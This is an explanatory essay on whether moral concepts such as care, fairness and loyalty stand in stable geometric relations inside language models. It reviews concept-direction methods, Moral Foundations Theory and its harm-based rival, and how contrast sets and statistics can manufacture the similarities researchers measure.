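# Do Moral Concepts Stand in Consistent Relations Inside Language Models?

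## The question and the background it needs

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, converts text into long lists of numbers and uses them to compute the next word. Researchers can read these numbers while the program runs. Some have begun to search these numbers for moral concepts such as harm, fairness and loyalty, and to study how these concepts relate to one another inside the program, apart from what it writes about morality.

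A woman repeats a secret that her oldest friend told her, and a shopkeeper sells a customer a repaired phone as new. Most people would call the first a betrayal and the second cheating, and would see them as different wrongs with something in common. If a language model's internal numbers for sentences about betrayal share one feature, and its numbers for sentences about cheating share another, we can measure how close the two features are. We call the relation between them fixed if this closeness stays roughly the same when we change the examples, the method of measurement, the model, or the language, for instance to Turkish. The relation matters in practice if it also bears on what the model does when loyalty to a friend conflicts with fairness to a stranger.

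Questionnaire answers cannot settle whether moral concepts stand in consistent relations inside a language model. The model may reproduce the moral phrasing of its training text with no stable organisation of concepts behind it, and its answers can look the same either way. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls this worry "moral mimicry".

### Concepts as directions

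A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model represents it as a list of numbers called a hidden state. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. To get one list for a whole sentence, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) averages the hidden states of all the tokens, while Yu and colleagues use the hidden state of the last token. Either way, the sentence becomes a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

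A concept direction is an arrow in that space. The simplest recipe takes the average hidden state of texts that express a concept, subtracts the average hidden state of texts that do not, and scales the result to length 1:

v = (mean of A − mean of B) / ‖mean of A − mean of B‖

Here A might be 32 sentences about betrayal, and B (the contrast set) 32 neutral sentences of similar length and topic. The choice of B affects the answer a good deal. Another method trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that sorts the two kinds of text, and uses its weights as the arrow. To score any new text for the concept, we multiply its hidden state by the arrow entry by entry and add up the products.

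The same multiplication, applied to two arrows of length 1, gives their cosine similarity. The value is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, unlike in two or three, two random arrows are almost always nearly perpendicular, and their cosine is typically within a few hundredths of zero. A modest value can therefore be a real finding. At the seventh layer of OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.29 between the direction for loyalty and betrayal and the one for fairness and cheating. The angle between them is about 73 degrees, so they are far from identical, but their cosine is much larger than two random arrows would typically have.

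All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode concepts as directions. Reblitz-Richardson credits Park and colleagues (2024) with stating it formally and points to two precedents. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in 2016 that gender bias occupies an identifiable subspace of word representations, and Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction governs whether chat models refuse a request. These cases are encouraging but do not guarantee that models encode betrayal or sanctity the same way. As Yu and colleagues note, one direction can mix several unrelated things, so a direction labeled "loyalty" may also capture friendship, the military or sport.

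### Moral foundations and the harm-based rival

Most of this research takes its list of concepts from Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first proposed in 2004. They compared moral concerns to taste. Cuisines differ widely but all have to please the same few taste receptors, and cultures might similarly build very different moralities on a few innate sensitivities. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013) lists five foundations, each paired with its violation: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. Some versions add liberty and oppression. The theory describes what people moralize, not what they ought to moralize.

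The foundations fall into two groups. The individualizing foundations are care, fairness and, where it is included, liberty, and they protect individuals. The binding foundations are loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) reports four studies in which liberals relied more on care and fairness than on the other three, while conservatives relied on all five more equally.

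Yu and colleagues predict from this grouping that care should lie closer to fairness than to authority inside models, and that the other concepts on the list should follow the same pattern. The betrayed friend and the cheated customer should then fall on opposite sides of the main divide.

Landy and Bartels (2018) point out that psychologists usually present the theory as one about evolution and culture, not about concepts, so whether people's own moral concepts sort into the two groups is an open question. A language model also has no evolutionary past. If its directions did fall into the two groups, that would be evidence that the grouping is present in human writing, but it would not show how humans acquired it.

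The main rival account reduces the list to one item, harm. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2018) begin with a sentence containing a nonsense verb: "The man intentionally gished the little girl, who cried." Readers condemn the man without knowing what he did. Schein and Gray explain this by proposing that moral judgment relies on a template of harm, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable victim. On their account, people condemn an act in proportion to the broken norm, negative feeling and perceived harm involved, and the harm distinguishes immoral acts from those that are only odd or disgusting.

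They accept that people hold many values, but they see foundations as being like genres of music, which are useful names for varieties rather than separate mechanisms. They describe loyalty and purity as "transformations" or "intermediaries" of harm, meaning that people expect violations of these values to do concrete damage, for example to a child's soul or the nation. Gray and Pratt (2024) restate the position in *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, with perceived harm as the common theme and culture as the source of variety. Some newer evidence also supports this view. In twelve studies reported in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues found that beliefs about who is especially vulnerable usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgment better than the foundations did.

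Graham and colleagues had already criticized an earlier version of the harm account for stretching the word "harm" to cover whatever people find morally bad. They also argued that it cannot explain why unrelated disgust makes moral judgments harsher, or why people condemn someone's character over a harmless act. Schein and Gray reply that researchers declared such acts harmless, but participants report plenty of harm in them when asked. The two sides disagree about whether people perceive harm before or after they condemn an act.

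Angles between directions are poorly suited to deciding between pluralism and Schein and Gray's harm-based view. Yu and colleagues treat the separability of moral directions as support for pluralism, but Schein and Gray also expect people to talk about loyalty and purity in different terms. A model trained on such talk could form separate directions whichever theory is true of the human mind. A more pointed test would be whether the part that moral directions share lines up with perceived harm in particular.

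### How the foundations relate in people

A human pattern would be useful for comparison with the models, and Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) looked for one in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the societies that supply most of psychology's participants.) They wrote a 36-item questionnaire and gave it to 3,902 people in 19 populations. It splits fairness into equality (everyone gets the same) and proportionality (everyone gets what they earned), because they found that the two behave as distinct concerns. The correlation between them averaged only 0.21 across the 19 populations and ranged from about zero in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates.

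For each population they then drew a network in which each foundation is a node and the strength of the tie between two nodes is their correlation after controlling for all the other foundations. An algorithm then looks for clusters. In American data the clusters largely match the theory. Among 262,629 people who took the older questionnaire, care and fairness were almost entirely separate from loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). A smaller American sample on the new questionnaire gave a similar split, with proportionality in the binding cluster alongside loyalty, authority and purity.

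Elsewhere the split mostly disappeared, with the algorithm finding a single cluster in 16 of the 19 populations. In Ireland and New Zealand it found two clusters, one containing care and equality and the other containing the remaining foundations. Peru also had two, but there equality was grouped with purity. The most central foundation, meaning the one with the strongest ties overall, was authority in 14 populations, loyalty in Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Argentina, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco. Each population had only about 200 respondents, so any single network is rough and the Peru result is weak evidence. The general finding that the two-group pattern is far from universal is harder to attribute to noise.

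The same five moral factors could appear in every country and still relate to one another differently from one country to the next. So although *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, a study of 30 societies with a short form of the older questionnaire, seems to suggest that these relations are consistent, it addresses whether the same factors appear everywhere. Atari and colleagues cite a 27-country study that came to the opposite conclusion on that question.

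So a model is not wrong just because its directions do not form the two groups. It departs from the theory and from the American data, but so do most of the populations in the study. The networks and the angles also measure different things, so they might agree but need not. A tie in these networks means that people who endorse one value strongly tend to endorse another, while a small angle between two directions means that a model's hidden states shift in similar ways when texts turn to either subject.

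Honesty is perhaps the value that AI developers care about most, but it is not one of the moral foundations. Graham and colleagues listed honesty and deception, along with ownership and efficiency, among several candidates they were still studying. The shopkeeper with the repaired phone plainly lies, but under the theory the case counts as cheating. Findings about the foundations therefore do not automatically extend to honesty. Researchers who study honesty inside models mostly start from other schemes, such as Shalom Schwartz's circle of ten basic values.

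### Three possible patterns

Reblitz-Richardson distinguishes three ways a set of moral directions could be arranged. They could all coincide, which the paper calls collapse. The model would then represent that a text concerns morality, but it would represent a betrayed friend and a cheated customer in the same way. The directions could instead all be perpendicular, which the paper calls isolation, so that nothing linked one concept to another. Or they could be distinct but share a component, which the paper calls integration.

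A little algebra shows how the three connect. Suppose that each direction vᵢ has one part along a common arrow m and another part along an arrow uᵢ of its own, with all these arrows of length 1 and mutually perpendicular. If every pair of directions has the same cosine c, then

vᵢ = √c · m + √(1 − c) · uᵢ

The common part accounts for a fraction c of each direction's squared length, which is all of it when c = 1, a quarter when c = 0.25, and none when c = 0, where only the individual parts remain. Real directions are never this regular, but their average cosine can be read roughly as the common part's share of the squared length.

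Average cosines of 0.1 and 0.7 both fit the middle pattern, though they describe very different models. Besides a positive average, Reblitz-Richardson's definition of integration requires that the differences between pairs reflect relationships known from moral psychology, which the average cannot show. We also can't tell from the formula what m is. It might be moral relevance, perceived harm, as Schein and Gray would expect, or only the emotional charge of sentences about wrongdoing. It might even come from the contrast set.

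### Five senses of "consistent"

Researchers who call a model's moral concepts consistent can mean at least five things, and a model that is consistent in one of these senses may not be consistent in another.

Calling the relations consistent may mean that they hold when the texts change. Reblitz-Richardson computed directions in OLMo-2 7B, a larger model of the same family, from two unrelated collections of texts. One was written for the project, mostly by another language model. The other consisted of 30 short scenarios that psychologists had written and validated years earlier. For any one foundation, the two resulting directions had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21. Although the individual directions changed a great deal, the broad pattern among them remained, with the six directions having a positive average cosine with one another in both collections.

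"Consistent" may mean that different methods of measurement agree. On the same sentences in the smaller model, vectors from linear probes and vectors from differences of averages had a cosine similarity of about 0.7, so they were related but not interchangeable.

Consistency across models can only be judged by comparing their relational geometry, the full table of angles among the concepts. The concept vectors themselves can't be compared directly. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers in the larger OLMo model and 2,048 in the smaller one, so their vectors have different lengths, and even two models of equal size have unrelated axes.

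Both comparisons are possible between languages, because a multilingual model represents English and Arabic in the same space. It is less clear here that consistency is desirable. If people in Belgium and the Emirates differ as much as the questionnaires suggest in how they relate equality to what people deserve, a model that relates these concepts the same way in every language would be consistent but would misdescribe at least one of the two groups.

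The last sense concerns the model's behavior. A probe can show that information about betrayal is present in a hidden state, but not that the model's answer depends on it. Yu and colleagues test for this dependence by steering, which means adding a multiple of a concept direction to the hidden states while the model runs and checking whether its moral judgments shift. Even a clear shift would not show that the model's judgments are consistent in ordinary use, without steering. The angle between the directions for betrayal and cheating could be the same in every test, and the model could still excuse a disloyal friend in one conversation and condemn her in the next.

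## How relations between concepts are measured, and how the method can create them

The cosine between two concept directions depends on both the model and the method used to compute the directions. Some methods fix the average cosine before anyone runs the model, so a cosine means little until we know the method.

### Three ways to compute a direction

Suppose we have n pairs of sentences, each pairing a sentence about betrayal with a matched neutral one. Call the two hidden states of pair i pᵢ and qᵢ, and their difference dᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ. In this notation the difference of means, before we scale it to length 1, is

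d̄ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Im and Li (2025) prove in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that adding d̄ to every neutral hidden state brings those states closer to their partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This is a good reason to use d̄ for steering, but it doesn't show that d̄ gives the most accurate angles.

The second method trains a linear probe. It looks for weights w and a constant b that make

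P(betrayal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

match the labels as closely as possible over all the hidden states h, and the direction is w / ‖w‖. If both groups of hidden states have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ (a table of how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together), the ideal weights are proportional to Σ⁻¹d̄. The probe thus starts from the difference of means and plays down directions in which sentences vary a lot for other reasons, such as style.

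Probe weights are poorly determined when there are few examples. Reblitz-Richardson fits 2,049 adjustable numbers to 64 sentences, and in 2,048 dimensions a flat boundary can separate 64 points under almost any labelling. Many weight vectors therefore fit perfectly, and the one that training produces depends on details of the training. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions from two halves of the same English material in one small model. Differences of means agreed at 0.86 and probe weights at only 0.52, but the researchers had picked the layer that suited the means. Probe software often divides each coordinate by its spread before training, so they also had to divide the weights by the same spreads afterwards. Otherwise the cosines would have referred to different coordinates.

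The third method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Applied to the paired differences, it gives

v = the unit vector u for which the variance of u·dᵢ is largest

Im and Li point out that in the ideal case, where every pair differs by exactly the same vector, the differences would not vary and the method could not identify a direction. With real pairs, it can pick up differences between the pairs instead of the shift they share. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) avoids this by flipping the sign of each difference at random. The flipped differences average about zero, so their variance along u is the average of (u·dᵢ)², which equals the original variance plus (u·d̄)², the contribution of the shared shift.

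PCA also does not determine the sign of a direction, since v and −v describe the same axis. *EasySteer* (2025) chooses the sign that gives the positive examples the higher average score. Without such a rule, a cosine of 0.3 between two directions could just as easily be −0.3.

### The contrast set can fix the average

Take k unrelated concepts. Let xᵢ be the average hidden state of the texts for concept i, measured from some common starting point, and suppose that every xᵢ has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The starting point does not matter, because it cancels in every subtraction.

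Suppose first that each concept has its own matched neutral texts, with average nᵢ. A neutral average may resemble its own concept as closely as we like, provided it is unrelated to the other concepts and their neutral texts. For any two concepts,

(xᵢ − nᵢ)·(xⱼ − nⱼ) = xᵢ·xⱼ − xᵢ·nⱼ − nᵢ·xⱼ + nᵢ·nⱼ = 0

Every cosine is 0, as it should be for unrelated concepts.

Now compare all the concepts with a single neutral set, whose average n also has length 1 and is perpendicular to every xᵢ. One term survives:

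(xᵢ − n)·(xⱼ − n) = n·n = 1, while ‖xᵢ − n‖² = 1 + 1 = 2

The cosine is 1/2 for every pair. All the arrows start from the same point n, so they share the component −n. If n has length s instead of 1, the cosine becomes s² / (1 + s²), which is 0.2 when s is 0.5 and 0.8 when s is 2. The value of 0.5 therefore depends on the neutral average having the same length as the concept averages.

Reblitz-Richardson tried both designs on six non-moral concepts, including verb tense, grammaticality and sentiment. The average cosine was 0.013 with matched neutral sentences and 0.53 with one shared set of 40 neutral statements. The moral foundations gave about 0.26 with matched sentences, so a shared contrast set cannot explain that result.

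Reblitz-Richardson's check on the psychologists' 30 scenarios found cosines from 0.42 to 0.62, which may well be partly due to its shared neutral baseline. Reblitz-Richardson attributes their size to having only five scenarios per foundation. But independent noise in each foundation's average would tend to lower the cosines, whereas the shared baseline would raise them. Six unrelated concepts would also have a positive average cosine in this design, so the positive average is weak evidence of anything moral.

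A further option is to compare each concept with all the others. Write x̄ for the average of all k concept averages. Then

xᵢ − (average of the other k − 1) = k/(k − 1) · (xᵢ − x̄)

so this design amounts to subtracting the overall average. For unrelated concepts of length 1,

(xᵢ − x̄)·(xⱼ − x̄) = 0 − 1/k − 1/k + 1/k = −1/k

‖xᵢ − x̄‖² = 1 − 2/k + 1/k = (k − 1)/k

and the cosine is −1/(k − 1). With five concepts it is −0.25.

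This happens even when the concepts are related. After the subtraction, the k vectors add up to zero, so the sum of all their dot products with one another and with themselves is also zero. If the vectors are equally long, the k squared lengths must cancel against the k(k − 1) dot products between different concepts, and the average cosine between different concepts is −1/(k − 1) whatever the model has learned. The subtraction also removes any component that all the concepts share, so only differences between pairs can still be informative.

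Yu and colleagues draw their contrast texts either from the remaining foundations or from a separate set about breaches of social convention. With five foundations and equal numbers of texts, using the remaining foundations pushes the average similarity between directions toward −0.25. Using the separate set pushes it up, because every foundation is contrasted with the same texts. The choice also matters for the dispute between pluralists and Schein and Gray. If perceived harm were equally present in all five foundations, subtracting the remaining foundations would remove it, and the directions would look separate even if Schein and Gray's harm account were right.

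Subtracting an average is still reasonable when the question is which pairs of vectors are closer than others. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, subtract the mean of 20 value vectors before comparing them with a theoretical circle. This forces the average cosine to about −1/19 if the vectors have similar lengths, but their test depends only on how the pairs compare with each other. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common shortcut for when matched texts are unavailable, which is to use the whole dataset as the contrast set. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) subtracts the average of 100 assorted words because the common component would otherwise dominate the cosines. In a study of shared moral content, however, the common component is what the researchers want to measure.

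### Opposites, authors and noise

Even when measuring a single concept, researchers must choose what to compare it with. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, give the example of "This film is wonderful", which can be compared with the opposite judgment, "This film is awful", or with a sentence that makes no judgment, "This film lasts two hours".

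For moral concepts, comparing a concept with its opposite can isolate something different from comparing it with neutral text. Suppose that moral relevance adds a vector m to any sentence about loyalty or betrayal, and that goodness adds g to the loyal sentences and −g to the disloyal ones. Loyal minus disloyal is then 2g, because m cancels, while disloyal minus neutral is m − g. If loyalty and fairness share a component, it may be general approval under the first contrast and a mixture of moral relevance and disapproval under the second.

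The directions also depend on who wrote the texts. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) had two language models write contrasting texts for six concepts from identical instructions. Directions from the two sets had an average cosine of 0.667. For one concept, repetition, they pointed opposite ways, although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. A single language model wrote most of Reblitz-Richardson's moral sentences, so the similarity between the directions derived from them could partly reflect how that model writes about wrongdoing.

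Using the same neutral texts for every concept also adds shared noise, because any chance peculiarity in those texts enters every direction with the same sign and raises the cosines. *From Stories to Features* (2026), which covers 1,036 concepts, splits each concept's stories into halves and compares a direction from one half with another concept's direction from the other half, so that sampling noise common to both cannot make them look alike. Splitting the stories does not remove a systematic bias, such as a neutral set written in one flat style, because both halves contain it.

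### Statistics that add less than they seem to

Researchers often report how much of the variance among a set of directions lies along one leading axis. A large share follows from the average cosine between the directions, so it isn't separate evidence that they have a common component.

Put the cosines among k directions into a table with 1 on the diagonal and c everywhere else. Multiplying this table by a column of ones gives 1 + (k − 1)c in every row, so the column of ones is an eigenvector (a column that the table only stretches) and 1 + (k − 1)c is its eigenvalue, the factor of stretching. The other k − 1 eigenvalues are all 1 − c. Together they add up to k, and for positive c the leading axis has the share

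[1 + (k − 1)c] / k

For k = 6 and c = 0.26 this is (1 + 1.3)/6, or about 0.38. Six perpendicular directions would give 1/6, or about 0.17. We can also write the formula as c + (1 − c)/k. The share exceeds c because the leading axis picks up the common part and a little of each direction's individual part. When the cosines differ from pair to pair, using their average as c gives the smallest possible share. Reblitz-Richardson's measured shares are within 0.01 of this minimum in all three constructions tested, so Reblitz-Richardson calls the share "a re-expression of the mean cosine".

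The number of dimensions that the directions fill is even less informative. Reblitz-Richardson subtracts the mean of the six directions and counts the axes needed to cover 90% of the remaining variance. After the subtraction, the six vectors add up to zero, so each is determined by the other five and together they fill at most five dimensions. Random directions give this maximum count of five, because they are nearly perpendicular and spread their variance almost evenly over the five axes, so four axes cover only about 80%.

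The low average cosine rules out collapse into a single moral direction. The count does not establish even that, though Reblitz-Richardson takes it to. Six directions with a cosine of 0.99 between every pair would also give a count of five, because the subtraction removes nearly everything they have in common and the tiny remainders spread evenly over five axes.

The test for Moral Foundations Theory's two groups has a different limit. Even a perfect match with the theory would miss the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Reblitz-Richardson subtracts the average cosine between the groups from the average within them, and compares the result for the theory's division with the result for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two groups of three. There are 20 ways to pick three foundations out of six, but only ten divisions, because picking care, fairness and liberty makes the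 same division as picking loyalty, authority and sanctity. The p-value is the fraction of divisions that do at least as well as the theory's own, counting that one, so it can never fall below 1/10.

The number of concepts limits how small p can be, so adding more sentences would not help. There are also ten ways to divide five foundations into a group of two and a group of three. Eight concepts could be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, which would make the smallest possible p about 0.03.

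### The choice of coordinates

All these calculations take the cosine itself for granted. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, question it. At its last step a language model assigns a vector λ(x) to the text so far and a vector γ(y) to each possible next word, and

P(y | x) is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

If we multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every text vector by the transposed inverse of A, each product λ(x)·γ(y) stays the same, and so does every prediction. Training depends only on the predictions, so it doesn't favor either version. But the angles between vectors can change. For example, tripling the first coordinate turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8.

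Their reply is to choose a way of measuring angles that respects meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as language and gender can: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable. A causal inner product is a rule for multiplying vectors under which all separable concepts are perpendicular. They assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, add one simplifying choice for which they have no principle, and arrive at

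⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. If we multiply the word vectors by A, this matrix changes to compensate and the result stays the same.

Park and colleagues tested this on 27 word-level concepts in a LLaMA-2 model with 7 billion parameters. The vectors for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as different verb endings, were not. Adding the matching male-to-female vector to the model's text vectors made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but barely changed the odds of "King" against "king".

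This scheme is harder to apply to moral concepts, because pluralists disagree with Schein and Gray about whether an act can be unfair without seeming harmful. If it can, care and fairness are separable, and a causal inner product has to make them perpendicular. Applying the definition requires first deciding whether they are separable, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*. The covariance formula is equivalent to "whitening", which stretches the space until the word vectors vary equally in every direction. They found that after whitening, words for joy and sadness look nearly perpendicular, but so do categories made of random objects and vectors from an untrained model. The cosines between random directions in n dimensions scatter around zero with a spread of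 1/√n, about 0.02 for n = 2,048. A value near zero under the causal inner product is therefore poor evidence that the model has learned to separate two concepts.

The argument about A also concerns only the last step of the model, but most moral directions come from the middle layers, which Park and colleagues say they do not address. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, examine a similar freedom inside the attention mechanism, where the model matches words with earlier words. One can change the coordinates of the matching vectors freely without affecting any output, so cosines between these vectors describe only one version of the model. Yao and colleagues want researchers to show that such cosines are stable across training runs before drawing any wider conclusion from them. This change of coordinates does not affect the main hidden states,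 so it gives no reason to reject angles between them.

Yao and colleagues add that a change of coordinates A multiplies differences of means by A but probe weights by the transposed inverse of A. The cosine of about 0.7 between Reblitz-Richardson's two kinds of direction is therefore meaningful only once we have chosen a geometry.

*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the three inventors of the causal inner product, argues that no flat geometry is enough. It measures the distance between two final hidden states by how much the model's predictions differ. *FishBack* (2026) extends this measure to earlier layers with the matrix G = JᵀHJ, where H records how sensitive the predictions are to the final hidden state and J records how a small change at the earlier layer alters that state. G varies with the text, so two moral directions could be perpendicular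 for one sentence and not for another. A single table of cosines would then be an approximation at best.

### Concepts that are not lines

Every method so far also assumes that one direction per concept is enough. Yao and colleagues cite the days of the week and the months, which models arrange in circles and therefore need two dimensions to represent. If a moral concept's texts lay in a ring around the neutral texts, the two groups would have the same average, so the difference of means would be zero. A linear probe would do no better than chance, although the groups would be easy to tell apart. A gentler curve causes a milder problem. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) explains that moving in a straight line between two points assumes that the space is flat, whereas the model's hidden states may follow a curve. If betrayals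 from trivial to grave lay along such a curve, the direction we measured would depend on how grave our examples were.

Reblitz-Richardson replies that linear probes classify moral sentences almost perfectly, which suggests that straight directions carry most of the signal, but grants that there may also be curved structure. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues show how much one line can leave out for sentiment, politics and depression. They replace the line with a conceptor, a filter that keeps many directions at different strengths. In the final layers, 20 directions captured 14.5 to 56.2 percentage points more of the contrast in unseen groups of texts than the line through the two means. They acknowledge that some of the extra directions may reflect topic or wording.

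A concept may also be represented as a region. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) notes that many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, a text may or may not be about an animal, but "animal" has no opposite. The paper represents such categories as solid shapes with flat faces. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds regions from attributes, each with a direction and a threshold. A concept is the region where a hidden state passes the thresholds for all the concept's attributes, so "bird of prey" is the region where "flies" and "hunts" overlap. Betrayal might similarly require that someone relied on a person and that the person let them down.

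The region for one concept can lie wholly inside the region for another, as birds of prey lie inside birds, and Xiong scores inclusion separately in each order. The cosine between two directions is the same in either order. If people see every betrayal as a harm but not every harm as a betrayal, as the harm account suggests, a cosine could show that the two concepts are related but not that harm includes betrayal.

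## One moral direction or several

Early studies of morality inside language models looked for a single axis running from wrong to right. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) found one in BERT, an older language model from Google. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?", represented each question as a vector, and applied PCA. The leading axis, which they called the moral direction, covered 25.64% of the variance. They then scored other phrases along it and compared the scores with yes-or-no answers from 29 students and from 234 people online, finding correlations of 0.78 and 0.79. "Killing people" scored −1, the bottom of the scale, and "killing time" scored 0.4. Some scores differed sharply from people's answers. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, although most of the online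 participants approved of it.

This result depended largely on the choice of verbs. Schramowski and colleagues chose good, neutral and bad actions based on earlier research, and PCA finds the direction along which its inputs differ most. When they drew verbs at random, the leading axis covered only about 15% of the variance, and its scores correlated moderately with people's answers or not at all. So BERT places good and bad actions along a line, but the study could not show whether disloyal and unfair acts also differ in some other way.

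Fitz (2023), in *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?*, looked for a fairness dimension in sentence vectors from a model based on GPT-3.5. Fitz built the dimension by adding up five differences between sentence vectors, including "it was joyous" minus "it was sad" and "it was beneficial" minus "it was harmful". Fair and unfair sentences fell into two separate regions along it. But a dimension built from joy, benefit and reward would probably separate most pleasant events from most unpleasant ones, so the result is about general goodness at least as much as fairness.

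### Six foundations in three small models

Both studies built their axis from texts chosen to range from good to bad, which favors finding a single good–bad axis. Reblitz-Richardson instead compared each moral foundation with matched neutral text in three base models. These were the two OLMo-2 models described earlier and OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer has 64 small sub-networks and sends each token through only eight of them.

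Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote most of the sentences, producing 1,200 candidate pairs from hand-written examples. Filters for length, similarity and telltale words, and a language model acting as judge, cut these to 240 pairs, 40 per foundation. Reblitz-Richardson used 32 pairs per foundation for training and eight for testing, and fitted six probes at every layer, which gives 96 directions in a 16-layer model.

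Each probe reached 100% accuracy at some layer, but a perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%. In OLMo-2 1B, even the first layer's probes classified at least 15 of the 16 correctly. This suggests that vocabulary alone supplies much of the signal, since the model has combined little context by then. More importantly, each probe only has to distinguish a moral sentence from its neutral counterpart. One general detector of moral content could pass all six tests, so the accuracies cannot show that the model distinguishes loyalty from fairness.

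The angles are better evidence for that. The average cosine among the six directions was about 0.26 in OLMo-2 1B and stayed between 0.23 and 0.27 from the seventh layer on. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.24 in the 7B model and from 0.22 to 0.29 in the mixture-of-experts model. By the formula given earlier, about a quarter of each direction's squared length is common to all six, and the rest is specific to that direction.

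Noise makes directions look further apart than they are. Suppose that two separate sets of sentences for the same foundation give directions with a cosine of r, and that the errors for different foundations are unrelated. Then

measured cosine ≈ r × true cosine

Reblitz-Richardson checked stability by redrawing the 32 pairs with replacement 200 times and retraining. From the seventh layer on, the new directions had an average cosine of about 0.8 or more with the original. But each redraw reuses about 63% of the original pairs, so directions trained on fresh sentences would probably agree less. In the small model discussed in the previous section, probe directions from two halves of the same material agreed at only 0.52. If r were about 0.5 here too, the true average cosine between the moral directions would be roughly 0.5 instead of 0.26, and they would still be far from coinciding.

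The comparison with six non-moral concepts, which had an average cosine of 0.013, still holds clearly after this correction. All six non-moral probes also reached 100% accuracy, so failed probes do not explain the low cosine. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled the sentence pairs, the gap between the moral and non-moral averages was 0.223, with a 95% interval from 0.202 to 0.244.

The gap's implications for morality are less clear. The non-moral concepts were sentiment, register (formal or informal style), grammaticality, tense, number and topic, which are largely unrelated, whereas the six moral foundations belong to one family. Six sports or six kinds of illness would presumably share a component as well. The comparison therefore shows that the method does not create similarity between unrelated concepts. Showing that the moral foundations are unusually close would require comparing them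 with another family of related concepts.

The claim that each foundation's direction has a distinct part also needs more support. Directions for the same foundation from Reblitz-Richardson's two collections of texts had a cosine of at most 0.21. By the same method, different foundations had an average cosine of about 0.4 within the main collection and at least 0.42 within the psychologists' 30 scenarios. On average, a loyalty direction was therefore more similar to the other foundations' directions from its own collection than to the loyalty direction from the other collection. Shared neutral texts inside each collection and the noise from having five scenarios per foundation could explain much of this. A further test could compare the loyalty direction from one collection with the loyalty and fairness directions from the other. If it were no closer to loyalty than to fairness, the apparent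 differences between foundations might come from the particular sentences used for each one.

### Moral content or emotional charge

Sentences about cruelty or betrayal are usually more upsetting than their neutral twins, so the component that the six directions share might be emotional charge. Reblitz-Richardson names this as the main remaining objection. Including sentiment among the non-moral concepts does not answer it, because sentiment was the only emotional concept in that set and the comparison could not show whether emotional concepts share a component. Reblitz-Richardson proposes a control using emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral twins, but did not run it.

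*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) comes closest to supplying the missing evidence. Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others respect or break a different kind of norm: prudence (inspecting a tent before a trip or forgetting it), manners, taste, or good reasoning. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 passed. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how moral the difference was, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the others 0.2.

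Liga and colleagues tested 14 models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. In each model, they computed one direction from moral pairs and another from pairs about other norms, by subtracting the average hidden state of the worse versions from that of the better ones. The cosine similarity between the two directions ranged from 0.72 to 0.94, so the models represent cruel, rude and careless acts as bad in much the same way.

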